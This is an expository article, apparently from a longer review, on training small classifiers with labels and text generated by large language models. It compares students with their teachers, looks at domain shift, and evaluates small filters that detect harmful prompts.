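A gain of 30 points is possible only if the teacher's accuracy was 70% or lower. That is poor for a 70-billion-parameter model choosing among ten quite distinct requests in English or German, especially one that could write usable examples of all ten. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, beat the teacher without any training, usually with just two synthetic examples per class in its prompt, which also suggests that the teacher's prompt was at fault. The researchers did not test the teacher with examples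 in its classification prompt, so their results do not show how much of the students' lead would have remained.

An older experiment gives some idea. In *LLMaAA* (2023), ChatGPT marked the names of people, places and organisations in text. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of marked items that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of correct items that the model finds:

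$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Dataset | ChatGPT without examples | ChatGPT with five similar examples | BERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (OntoNotes) | 49.6 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| English (CoNLL03) | 55.7 | 81.3 | 82.8 |

The student learned from 500 sentences that ChatGPT had labelled using the better prompt. It beat the weakly prompted teacher by 24 and 27 points, but the well-prompted one by only 3.3 and 1.5. The lead also shrank as teachers improved. On the Chinese data, it fell from 27 points with GPT-3 to 3 with ChatGPT and 1 with GPT-4.

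**Averaging over noisy examples.** A student can also be more accurate than the labels it trains on. *LLMaAA* includes a simple proof for a task with two classes. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label with probability *p*, independently each time, and the student gives the correct label a probability *s*. The student's expected loss is

$$L(s)=-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)$$

The loss is lowest at *s* = *p*, where its derivative is zero. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student learns to give the correct label a probability of 0.7. Since that is more than half, the student predicts the correct label every time.

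In practice, the teacher labels each text once, so the student has to pool the labels of similar texts. This requires, roughly, that wrongly labelled texts have many correctly labelled neighbours, a condition that *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) calls "expansion". If a teacher is right 70% of the time on each of 15 similar texts and its errors are independent, the majority label is right about 95% of the time. Like SunGen's guarantee, this fails when the teacher's errors are consistent, because the neighbours are then wrong too.

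*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested how much random errors matter by flipping training labels for a 395-million-parameter filter that detects harmful text. With 30% of the labels flipped, the filter's F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. This result supports the averaging argument for independent errors, but it doesn't show how systematic errors would affect the filter.

Other evidence suggests that averaging alone may not put a student ahead of its teacher. *LLMaAA* reports an average F1 of 75.3 across three datasets, both for the well-prompted teacher and for students trained on 500 randomly chosen texts. The students' average rose to 79.2 only when the teacher labelled texts that a program had chosen because the student was least confident about them. Training also used 100 human-labelled examples to give doubtful labels less weight.

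*Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (2023) split the test sentences into two halves by the teacher's score. The student nearly matched the teacher on the higher-scoring half and beat it on the lower-scoring half. Sorting by the teacher's score exaggerates this contrast, because the lower-scoring half contains the teacher's unlucky guesses. However, the student also beat the teacher on the whole set, so it must have corrected some real errors.

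XLM-RoBERTa has one output for each class, so it always picks a class from the list, while a prompted language model can misname a class or answer in the wrong format. Such errors matter more when the output must follow a strict format, as in tool calling, where a model turns a request into a command that software can run.

Distil Labs, which offers a platform for training small models, found that its small models outperformed their teachers most in tool calling and in answering questions from memory. *Machine Learning Without Data*, by Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues, reports the company's own tests on ten datasets with two teacher–student pairs. Unlike Pecher and colleagues, Distil Labs gave the teachers examples when testing them. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

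| Task | Llama 3.3 70B teacher | Llama 3.2 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying shop products | 90.5 | 91 |
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 85 | 92 |
| Classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) | 91 | 89.5 |
| Redacting personal information | 85 | 87 |
| Ordering pizza through a tool | 50 | 70 |
| Using the Git programming tool | 81 | 95 |

The company says students do better because its filters remove the teacher's mistakes and because a small model can devote all its capacity to one task. The first reason is doubtful for classification, because the filters check length, format, similarity to other examples and required structure, but not whether a class label is correct. They could remove malformed tool calls, which fits the large gains in tool calling.

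The company also reports a 19-point gain when a 4-billion-parameter student answered questions from memory. The teacher had source documents when it wrote the training questions and answers but not when it was tested, so the student had in effect been trained on material that the teacher had to recall. A language model graded the answers to this task and the redaction task, so those scores are less certain than the exact-match scores for tool calling.

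**A sharper decision boundary.** A prompted model may be able to distinguish two classes but still choose one too often, perhaps because that class's name is a more common word. Training on equal numbers of examples from each class can correct this. ZeroGen gives a similar explanation for its results. A fixed set of outputs cannot explain them, because the prompted teacher also chose from a fixed list.

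Banking77, which has 77 closely related categories, was the only dataset on which both of Distil Labs' students scored below their teachers. This suggests that training doesn't mainly sharpen the boundaries between classes, since that should help most with classes that are hard to tell apart. The platform calls for only 10 to 50 seed examples, too few to show one from every category. The teacher also writes the data based on its own interpretation of the categories, so training has no obvious way to add a distinction that the teacher can't make, although it can correct overuse of one label.

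Weak prompting is the best-supported of these explanations for the largest gains. A fixed format seems to help most with structured outputs, and averaging and better boundaries probably explain smaller gains.

### Synthetic data compared with human data

Pecher and colleagues also trained XLM-RoBERTa on human-labelled examples from each task. Up to about 100 examples, human and synthetic data worked about equally well. Beyond that, the gains from synthetic data levelled off, while human data kept improving the student. With 400 examples, the human-trained student was up to 10 points more accurate in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 points more accurate in high-resource ones. Students trained on synthetic data also did worse than random guessing more often. Pecher and colleagues attribute the levelling off to a lack of variety in the synthetic texts. They requested "different"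 texts in their prompt but included no other instruction to vary them.

The real seed examples complicate this comparison, because a developer could train on them directly. Ten examples for each of ten intents make 100 labelled messages per language, about the point where the curves separate. Distil Labs' results suggest that adding synthetic data still helps. Students trained only on the seeds scored 88% on shop products and 81% on TREC, compared with 91% and 92% when synthetic data were added.

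In similar experiments, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) trained XLM-RoBERTa on 100 human or 100 synthetic examples per label in the same 11 languages. Their paper, *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, gives absolute F1 scores, which are shown below. The scores for synthetic data are averages over four teachers with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the prompting method that worked best overall for each task.

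| Task | Human, all languages | Synthetic, all languages | Human, English | Synthetic, English | Human, Welsh | Synthetic, Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 92.8 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 93.0 | 91.5 | 77.2 |
| Topic | 84.0 | 74.1 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 66.2 |
| Sentiment | 78.3 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 54.4 |

A small model can improve greatly on its teacher and still be far less accurate than one trained on human data. In Pecher's experiments, the gains over the teacher were largest in low-resource languages, but for Welsh intent classification, human data were still 14 points better. This can happen because teachers are often weak at both classifying and writing in such languages.

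Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the machine-written text and part from the machine labels. *Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Kaddour and Liu, 2023) separated the two using spoken commands to a home assistant. With about 1,150 human-labelled commands, the student reached 80.0% accuracy. Adding about 5,000 commands written by the teacher raised this only to 81.9%. Adding the same number of real commands labelled by the teacher raised it to 86.5%, close to the 87.7% reached by training on all 11,514 human-labelled commands.

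More recent work on real text found a similarly small loss. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared human and machine labels in training sets of 1,497 tweets each. Across four student models, human labels gave F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than machine labels. Using 7.6 times as many machine-labelled tweets narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. If a developer has plenty of unlabelled real text and permission to send it to the teacher, having the teacher label that text seems better than having it generate new text.

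Synthetic text did better in a narrow extraction task. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to find body parts and medical observations in chest X-ray reports. Models trained on synthetic sentences scored within 2 F1 points of models trained on the same number of expert-labelled ones. Radiology reports have a small vocabulary and many stock phrases, such as "no effusion", which makes them easier to imitate than customers' messages. The generator took its examples from the expert-labelled reports, so the result does not show that synthetic data can replace the experts.

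Adding synthetic sentences to the full expert set lowered F1 by 2 to 4 points for three of the four types of item. The researchers suspect that missing labels caused the drop, since the generator often left relevant phrases unmarked. But for the rarest type, uncertain findings such as "possible edema", adding 50 synthetic examples to only 50 expert-labelled ones raised F1 from about 61 to 71. This was a fairer test of synthetic data's value when labels are scarce, because the synthetic examples were made from just those 50.

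### Tasks where people disagree

The correct answer is harder to determine for subjective labels. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a language model labelled evaluative language more accurately than trainee linguists and about as accurately as a senior researcher. But agreement was too low for the researchers to consider either human or machine labels reliable for training a classifier.

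*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared models' labels with the majority votes of human annotators on subjective tasks. GPT-4 scored an average F1 of 47 and Llama 44. When the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as correct on one of the datasets, Llama scored 62. The two models agreed with each other more than with people, so a small model trained on GPT-4's labels could reproduce them well and still disagree with most human readers. Scores were inflated even when people had reviewed a model's suggested labels before the researchers used them as the correct answers.

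### Small safety filters

Many chatbots use a separate model to screen prompts for harmful requests. This filter has to check every message, so developers have a strong reason to make it small. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues had Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 existing prompts as safe or as belonging to one of seven harmful categories. They trained small models on these labels and tested them on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts.

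| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The Qwen student performed almost as well as a teacher 16 times its size. Its lower rate of false alarms could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. DistilBERT blocked more harmful prompts than the teacher, but it also blocked twice as many harmless ones. All three models let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts, so matching this teacher doesn't make a student a reliable filter.

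Rare categories needed special treatment. About 68% of the training prompts were safe, and only around 1,300 concerned self-harm. The researchers therefore gave examples of each harmful category *c* a weight of

$$w_c=\min\!\left(12,\ \sqrt{\frac{n_c^{-}}{n_c^{+}}}\right)$$

where *n*<sub>c</sub><sup>+</sup> is the number of examples in the category and *n*<sub>c</sub><sup>−</sup> the number outside it. In a small test network, removing these weights cut the share of harmful prompts blocked from 49% to 26%, because the network learned to call nearly everything safe.

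The proportion of harmful prompts in the test also affects how useful a filter looks. Over 99% of the prompts that the Qwen student blocked were harmful, but the test contained almost ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If only 1% of 100,000 real messages were harmful, a filter with the same error rates would block about 710 harmful messages and 3,800 harmless ones, so 84% of the blocked messages would be harmless. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately included many harmless prompts that look suspicious, but a filter for ordinary traffic still needs a very low false-alarm rate.

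Na compared filters at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%. The 395-million-parameter filter caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while a 1.24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning first caught 10.1%. Their ordinary F1 scores were almost the same (82.9 and 82.1). The small filter was better at ranking borderline cases. This is some evidence that it draws a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless cases, although it also started from a newer base model.

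Some companies report much larger advantages. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, a paper from the company DynamoAI, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained small filters on synthetic prompts generated from written policies. They report an average F1 score 21.6 points above GPT-4o's, and better results than they got by training on real data. But when a public benchmark had its own training set, they gave the generator unsafe examples from it. This tailored the filters to the benchmark's kind of text, so the result is weak evidence of how they would compare with GPT-4o on a new customer's messages.

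### How to test a task model

A sound test uses real text, labeled by people, that neither the student nor its data generator has seen. If the teacher labels the test, the score measures agreement with the teacher, and any mistakes the student copied from it count as correct. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did not use their teacher to label the test set, and they deleted training prompts that also appeared in the test data. Shetty and colleagues removed from the test any report used to seed the generator.

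The test also has to be large enough. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* randomly chosen texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 80% measured on 262 texts, the number that the Dutch housing study set aside for testing, has a margin of error of about 5 points. Many of the differences between students and teachers above are smaller than that. The margin does not include how much the student varies from one training run to another, which researchers can measure by repeating the training with different random starting points.

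The travel company from the first section could collect 500 real messages once its service is running and have two people label each one independently. How often they agree would show how clear the categories are. The company could then compare three models on the messages with settled labels: the synthetic-data student, the teacher with the same seed examples in its prompt, and a student trained on the seeds alone. If the synthetic-data student falls short, Pecher's results suggest that labelling a few hundred more real messages for training would help more than generating more text with the same prompt.

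## What happens when the text comes from a different domain

In ZeroGen, the prompt determines what kind of text the student learns from. A student trained on generated film reviews learns how people praise and criticise films. Some of this carries over to other subjects, because words like "terrible" are negative almost everywhere. Whether other words are positive or negative depends on the subject. Tan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Text Classification with Memory-Based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give the example of "long", which is negative when a restaurant review mentions a long waiting time but positive when a laptop review mentions long battery life.

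A developer who uses task models may have to generate a new dataset and train a new student for each new domain, while one who prompts the teacher directly can switch domains by changing a word in the prompt.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after such a move. The training text comes from a source domain *S* and the text in use from a target domain *T*. Each domain has a distribution of texts, *D*, and a rule for labelling them. For a task with two classes, every classifier *h* in a set of possible classifiers $\mathcal H$ satisfies

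$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

where *ε* is the error rate in each domain. The other two quantities are

$$d(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{D_S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{D_T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The divergence *d* is large if some pair of classifiers disagrees much more often in one domain than in the other. The best joint error *λ* is the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on the two domains.

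To prove the bound, let *h*\* be that best joint classifier. On target text, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most *d*/2 higher on target text than on source text. On source text, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they do so at a rate of at most *ε<sub>S</sub>*(*h*) + *ε<sub>S</sub>*(*h*\*). Adding these up gives the bound.

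With synthetic training data, the source error is how often the student disagrees with the teacher's labels on texts the teacher wrote. A synthetic validation set like ZeroGen's measures this error but does not reveal the teacher's mistakes.

Those mistakes also contribute to *λ*. Suppose the teacher counts "What would it cost to fly on Tuesday?" as a request to change a booking, while the travel company counts it as a price question. No classifier can agree with both, and more synthetic messages will not help. The company needs some labelled messages of its own to estimate *λ*.

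The divergence term measures how much the texts themselves differ, and the company can estimate it from unlabelled messages. To do so, it can mix equal numbers of real and synthetic messages and train a classifier to tell them apart. In a simpler version of the measure, if the best such classifier mislabels a share *e* of the messages, the term, which is half the divergence, equals 1 − 2*e*. At *e* = 0.5, the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of message and the term is zero. At *e* = 0.1, the term is 0.8, so the bound allows almost any error rate.

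A student can still do well when the divergence is large, because the separating classifier may rely on punctuation or length, which have little to do with the task. The bound is also loose when labels are noisy. In ZeroGen's film reviews, about 15% of the labels were wrong. If those errors were random, the source error and *λ* would each be at least 15%, and the bound would be at least 30% even with no divergence. The DistilBERT student's actual error on real reviews was about 16%.

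The student's confidence is not a reliable warning either. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish human-written from machine-written text on nine domains and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten domains. In 99.4% of 10,000 cases, the classifier gave one of the two labels a probability of at least 95%. Yet at a practical threshold, it labelled most of the human-written text from unseen domains as machine-generated.

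Ben-David and colleagues also analysed how to use a few labelled target examples. A developer can minimise a weighted error, *αε<sub>T</sub>* + (1 − *α*)*ε<sub>S</sub>*, which differs from the true target error by at most (1 − *α*)(*d*/2 + *λ*). A higher *α* reduces the effect of the shift, but makes the result depend more on chance when there are few target examples. The best weight therefore depends on the divergence and each dataset's size. On sentiment data, they found that intermediate weights beat using either dataset alone.

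### UniGen's method

In *UNIGEN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to train one sentiment classifier for all domains without human labels. Their prompt, "The text in positive sentiment is:", names no domain. GPT2-XL wrote a million texts from it, such as "Do not buy from this seller" and "You are beautiful, you are powerful, you are amazing."

With so little guidance, the teacher often writes text that doesn't fit the label. UniGen therefore has the teacher classify each finished text and uses the resulting probabilities, sharpened with a temperature of 0.1, as a soft label. It discards the text unless one of the two probabilities is above 0.7. It kept the sentence about the seller, which received 0.79 for negative.

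The program then runs SunGen's weighting procedure and keeps the 200,000 texts with high weights. The student trains on the ordinary classification loss plus half of a contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau'}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau'}}$$

The vector *z<sub>i</sub>* is the student's internal representation of text *i*. *P*(*i*) contains the other texts with the same label, *A*(*i*) contains all the other texts, and *τ*′ is a temperature, set to 0.2. The loss falls when vectors are more similar for texts with the same label than for texts with different labels. Praise for a city and praise for a person should therefore have similar vectors, even though they share few words.

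This works better with many texts to compare, but a training batch holds only a few, so UniGen keeps the vectors of 64 earlier texts in a memory bank. A copy of the student computes these vectors. At each step, the copy's parameters become a weighted average of their old values (99.9%) and the student's (0.1%). The copy therefore changes slowly, and the vectors stay comparable as the student learns. Only texts with a SunGen weight above 0.8 enter the bank.

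Choi and colleagues removed or replaced these parts one at a time, using a DistilBERT student and seven sentiment datasets.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.68 |
| The teacher's chosen class as the label, without probabilities | 74.45 |
| No relabelling | 73.22 |
| No filtered memory bank | 74.84 |
| No contrastive loss | 72.69 |
| Five domain-specific prompts, with the data pooled | 73.01 |

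The contrastive loss made the largest difference, about three points. The pooled dataset did surprisingly badly, given that its five prompts named the domains in the test. Choi and colleagues take this as support for the universal prompt. But an ordinary ZeroGen student trained only on film reviews averaged 74.02, which is higher than the student trained on all five domains with relabelling and the contrastive loss. Something other than breadth probably explains the pooled dataset's poor result.

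### Scores inside and outside the training domain

The same experiments included separate ZeroGen students for films, products, restaurants, electronics and tweets, each tested on all the domains. This table shows the accuracy of the DistilBERT students on five of the seven datasets.

| Training text | Films (SST-2) | Products (Amazon) | Restaurants (Yelp) | Electronics (CR) | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
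| Film reviews | **80.06** | 73.02 | 72.77 | 73.59 | 74.83 |
| Product reviews | 71.04 | **74.54** | 71.89 | 74.57 | 71.93 |
| Restaurant reviews | 77.32 | 74.01 | **77.94** | 74.89 | 73.74 |
| Electronics reviews | 73.77 | 72.38 | 73.21 | **78.82** | 74.58 |
| Tweets | 73.98 | 72.88 | 71.86 | 75.68 | **80.86** |
| UniGen, no domain | 77.67 | 75.06 | 74.81 | 79.86 | 81.41 |
| Prompting GPT2-XL | 82.15 | 79.06 | 78.04 | 80.30 | 80.38 |

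In every column, the best ZeroGen student is the one trained for that domain. It leads the other four by an average of 4.8 points. The lead is only 1.5 points on Amazon, perhaps because Amazon sells so many different things that no single kind of review is typical. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of the students' accuracy above chance carries over to other domains.

The size of the loss depends on the direction of transfer. The film student scores 1.5 points less than the product student on product reviews, but the product student scores 9 points less than the film student on film reviews. The divergence and the joint error in the bound are the same whichever domain is the source, so they cannot explain this difference. More likely, the product dataset was worse, since its student scored only 74.54 on its own domain, the lowest of the five.

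UniGen beat the specialised ZeroGen students on products, electronics and tweets. That comparison favours UniGen because it includes SunGen's weighting, which ZeroGen lacks. Specialised SunGen students beat UniGen in all five domains, by 0.6 to 5.9 points. Naming the domain in the prompt is still the better choice for a developer who knows the domain where the student will be used.

UniGen's advantage is in domains that nobody planned for. Its average over all seven datasets is only 0.2 points above the SunGen film student's, but three of the seven are film reviews. On the other four, UniGen leads by 3.1 points. This lead may come from the contrastive loss rather than the prompt, since the film student trained without that loss.

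### How much the student brings with it

Choi and colleagues conclude that UniGen passes the teacher's ability to work across domains on to the student. If the generated text carried that ability, any student able to learn the task should benefit, but the results appear to vary considerably between students.

| Student | Parameters | Pretrained on general text | UniGen average | Best single-domain SunGen average |
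|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 7 million | no | 64.52 | 72.16 |
| TextCNN | 10 million | no | 63.07 | 72.49 |
| TinyBERT | 14.5 million | yes | 73.97 | 73.49 |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | yes | 75.68 | 75.45 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | yes | 81.45 | 78.95 |

GPT2-XL, the teacher, averaged 78.25 when prompted. TextCNN is a small network that processes a few neighbouring words at a time, and TinyBERT is a compressed BERT. When both were trained on UniGen's data, TinyBERT scored almost 11 points more than TextCNN, with less than 50% more parameters. The two networks without pretraining did much better when trained on film reviews than on UniGen's broader texts, even though most of the test was not about films.

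Pretraining seems the most likely reason. A pretrained student already represents "delicious" and "gripping" as similar in some ways, so it only needs to learn which label they indicate. An LSTM also has to learn the similarity from the training texts, which may not use either word in a helpful context. Choi and colleagues also think that the student's prior knowledge helps. They did not include a DistilBERT trained from random parameters, which would have separated the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

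The drop in performance outside the training domain follows the same pattern. It averages 7.5 points for ZeroGen's LSTM students over the five datasets in the earlier table, compared with 4.8 for DistilBERT and 4.3 for RoBERTa. A RoBERTa student trained by SunGen on film reviews alone averaged 78.95 over all seven datasets, slightly more than the prompted teacher. Text from a universal prompt raised that average by 2.5 points, so RoBERTa had much of its generality without such text.

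Human-labelled text from other domains was also more useful than synthetic text written for no particular domain. On Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, UniGen's RoBERTa student averaged 80.52, and the prompted teacher averaged 79.59. Choi and colleagues compare the student's score with 93.70 for a method by Tan and colleagues, which trains on human-labelled reviews from three of the domains and tests on the fourth. However, the 93.70 comes from RoBERTa-Large, which is much bigger than UniGen's student.

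The same tests by Tan and colleagues include a fairer comparison. DistilBERT, which is smaller than UniGen's student, averaged 89.58 after ordinary training on 4,800 human-labelled reviews from the other three domains. With contrastive loss and a memory bank, it reached 90.28. All these reviews came from one shop, so the domain shift was mild, which probably explains some of the nine-point advantage. The result still suggests that a few thousand real reviews on related subjects train a better classifier than 200,000 of UniGen's texts.

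### How strong the teacher's score was

UniGen's RoBERTa student outscored its teacher, GPT2-XL, on all seven datasets, but the teacher's scores depend on the prompt. Choi and colleagues prompted the teacher with the same domain-free wording that they used to generate the data, and it scored 82.15 on SST-2 and 70.26 on IMDb. Ye and colleagues had obtained 89.22 and 80.64 from the same model with a prompt that mentioned film reviews. The student scored 84.86 and 72.24, below the teacher's scores with the film-review prompt.

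The prompt may not explain the whole difference. ZeroGen's DistilBERT student also scored lower on IMDb in Choi's rerun, 69.13 instead of 84.28, even though the prompt still named film reviews. Other parts of the set-up must differ, so Choi's scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how well each can perform.

The result was closer in a wider test on 29 categories of Amazon products, where the RoBERTa student averaged 89.51 and the prompted teacher 89.30. The student scored higher in 14 categories and lower in 15. Its small lead in the average comes entirely from appliances, where it scored 79.10 and the teacher 68.27. One small classifier still matched a model more than ten times its size on average, which is a good result even if the teacher could have done better with another prompt.

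Replacing GPT2-XL with newer models of about the same size lowered the DistilBERT student's average from 75.68 to 74.13 with Phi-1.5, 70.08 with Gemma-2b and 66.71 with Qwen2-1.5B. Choi and colleagues kept the prompt and sampling settings they had chosen for GPT2-XL, which may not suit other models. The student trained on Gemma's text improved on Amazon and Yelp but scored 52.03 on tweets, barely better than guessing, while the one trained on Phi's text scored 84.01 on tweets. These uneven results look more like the effect of mismatched settings than a general weakness of newer teachers.

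*Distilling Fine-grained Sentiment Understanding from Large Language Models* (2024) provides better evidence that newer teachers can produce good sentiment students. Small models trained on a large sentiment-specific corpus matched or beat their teachers on sentiment tests for which the small models had no labelled training data. But sentiment is an unusually favourable case, because "positive" and "negative" mean nearly the same thing for a film and a phone. Classifiers of customer requests have no such fixed labels, since a bank and an airline need different categories.

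### Inference data from 38 domains

Natural language inference uses the same labels for every subject, but it is harder than sentiment classification. The model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Developers use these models to check whether a summary or chatbot answer agrees with its source.

In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) built a training set for this task that covers varied domains and text lengths. They showed a large Google model 18 texts from eight domains, such as news and film reviews, and had it invent further domains and write texts for them. From about 1,000 samples, they picked 38 domains, including legal documents, recipes, phone conversations and children's stories. The model then wrote equal numbers of short and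 paragraph-length premises for each domain.

A second model, with 540 billion parameters, wrote a hypothesis and label for every premise. The finished dataset has 684,929 examples. Three of the researchers labelled 500 of them independently, and at least two agreed on 490. The synthetic label matched the majority label in 80% of cases.

They trained T5, a family of text models, on this dataset and on existing ones, then tested the students on TRUE, which combines 11 datasets of human judgments about whether a text agrees with a source. The score is the probability, as a percentage, that the student ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so guessing scores 50.

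| Student | Parameters | Best existing single dataset | Three existing datasets combined | Synthetic, 38 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | 65.21 | 65.33 | 72.06 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 81.46 | 82.20 | 84.72 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 83.72 | 85.69 | 85.75 |

The synthetic data helped the smallest student most, by nearly seven points. For the largest, it was no better than combining the three existing datasets. This fits the idea that a large pretrained student can already handle many kinds of text, while a small one depends more on its training data for this. But size mattered more than the choice of dataset. T5-large did better with any of the existing datasets than T5-small did with the synthetic one.

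The amount of data does not explain the gain over MNLI, the best-known human-labelled inference dataset. When Hosseini and colleagues cut the synthetic set to MNLI's 392,000 examples, accuracy hardly changed. The variety of domains may explain only part of the gain, because the main experiments changed domain and text length together. MNLI's premises are single sentences, whereas half of the synthetic ones are paragraphs, and many tests in TRUE involve longer texts.

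This method also depends more on human labels than ZeroGen does. The model that wrote the hypotheses was first trained on MNLI, although the training changed only 100 of its input vectors. Hosseini and colleagues tried prompting without this step and got poor examples. Their result is therefore about extending what a model learns from one human-labelled dataset to more domains.

Training on data made for a known target still gave better results than training on the 38-domain set. T5-XXL scored 88.06 on TRUE after training on TrueTeacher, a synthetic dataset of summaries built for checking factual consistency, compared with 85.75 after training on the 38-domain set. On the test sets of two other inference datasets, T5-small scored 15 to 16 points higher when trained on the matching dataset than on the 38-domain set.

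### Dialogue with unfamiliar categories

In dialogue state tracking, a model records what the user has asked for, such as the area, price range and number of nights for a hotel booking. Each kind of information is called a slot, and a new domain usually has new slots. Researchers usually give the model a written description of each slot so that it can fill slots that were not in its training data.

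Finch and Choi (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Synthetic Data Generation for Adaptable Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking*, suspected that existing datasets cover too few domains to teach this well. The two most popular have 7 and 16 domains, mostly about booking and scheduling. Finch and Choi had GPT-3.5 invent 1,003 scenarios, such as a surveyor valuing someone's land, and write five conversations for each. GPT-4 then converted each turn into questions and answers, and GPT-3.5 used these to create slot names, values and descriptions.

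The students trained on these conversations and then on MultiWOZ, a human-written dataset about travel. Each test used a MultiWOZ domain left out of their training. An answer counted only if the entire record was correct at that point in the conversation. For Llama 2 13B, adding the synthetic conversations raised the average score from 59.2% to 65.9%.

The gain did not depend on hidden similarities between the synthetic data and the test. With every synthetic scenario about hotels, restaurants, transport or travel planning removed, the average was 66.3%. The same removal reduced the benefit of the 16-domain dataset, from 65.1% to 61.8%. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that variety itself helps with unfamiliar domains.

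Synthetic data did not replace the human conversations, though. A student trained only on the synthetic stage scored 23.6%. Human checkers found 82% of the synthetic slot values correct, but a record counts as correct only if every slot is right. A model that is right 82% of the time on each of five independent slots would get the full record right only 37% of the time. The human data presumably also taught the student MultiWOZ's conventions for what belongs in the record.

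The benefit also depended on the training method. An 11-billion-parameter T5 gained 8.6 points when the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, but lost 1.4 when they trained all of the model's parameters. Finch and Choi suspect that full training on noisy labels overwrote useful knowledge from pretraining. These students are far larger than DistilBERT, so they had more of that knowledge to build on.

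Another approach is to describe the new domain and generate data for it. In *LAD*, Mehri, Altun and Eskenazi (2022) had GPT-3 rephrase one example message per category. On three datasets of customer requests, this raised accuracy from 31–54% to 51–68%. The same kind of student reached 93–97% when trained on thousands of human-labelled messages. Rephrasing one message varies the wording but cannot supply other situations in which a customer might make the same request.

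### New label sets and specialised text

Niu and Mower Provost (2025) later combined new text with new labels in *Contrastive Distillation of Emotion Knowledge from LLMs for Zero-Shot Emotion Recognition*. They had GPT-4 describe the emotions in 43,400 real Reddit comments in its own words. GPT-4 used 2,173 different terms, including "faint optimism" and "fear of abandonment", whereas the human annotators had 27 labels. A BERT student learned to place each comment near its terms in a shared vector space. For a new task, a developer supplies new emotion names, and the student picks the one closest to each comment.

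The table shows F1 averaged over the emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third column gives the scores for a BERT model that compares each text with dictionary definitions of the emotions and was not trained on any GPT-4 output.

| Test text | GPT-4 | Student | Dictionary definitions | BERT trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 11 emotions | 0.486 | 0.480 | 0.391 | 0.563 |
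| Descriptions of personal experiences, 7 emotions | 0.728 | 0.479 | 0.504 | 0.677 |

On tweets, which resemble Reddit comments, the student almost matched GPT-4. The researchers helped it by using labelled tweets to set how confident it had to be before reporting each emotion. On personal experiences, it fell far behind GPT-4 and did slightly worse than the dictionary method. People describing an event often leave the emotion unstated, so the reader has to work it out from the situation. The student may not have learned to do this, though Niu and Mower Provost's scores alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

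This student model nearly matched GPT-4 in a familiar domain, but that result poorly predicted its performance in an unfamiliar one. The results of the student models from Pecher and colleagues that beat Llama 3 70B may also be poor predictors of performance in other domains, because their training data imitated real examples from the task they were tested on.

Some domains are also hard for the teacher to imitate. *SNaRe* (2025) studied event detection, in which a model finds mentions of events and the words that signal them. STAR, an existing method, chooses the events first and then has a language model write text to fit. Students trained on STAR's data did reasonably well on news, but on social media posts and biomedical text they did worse than prompting the language model directly. The researchers attribute this to the language model's failure to write text typical of those domains.

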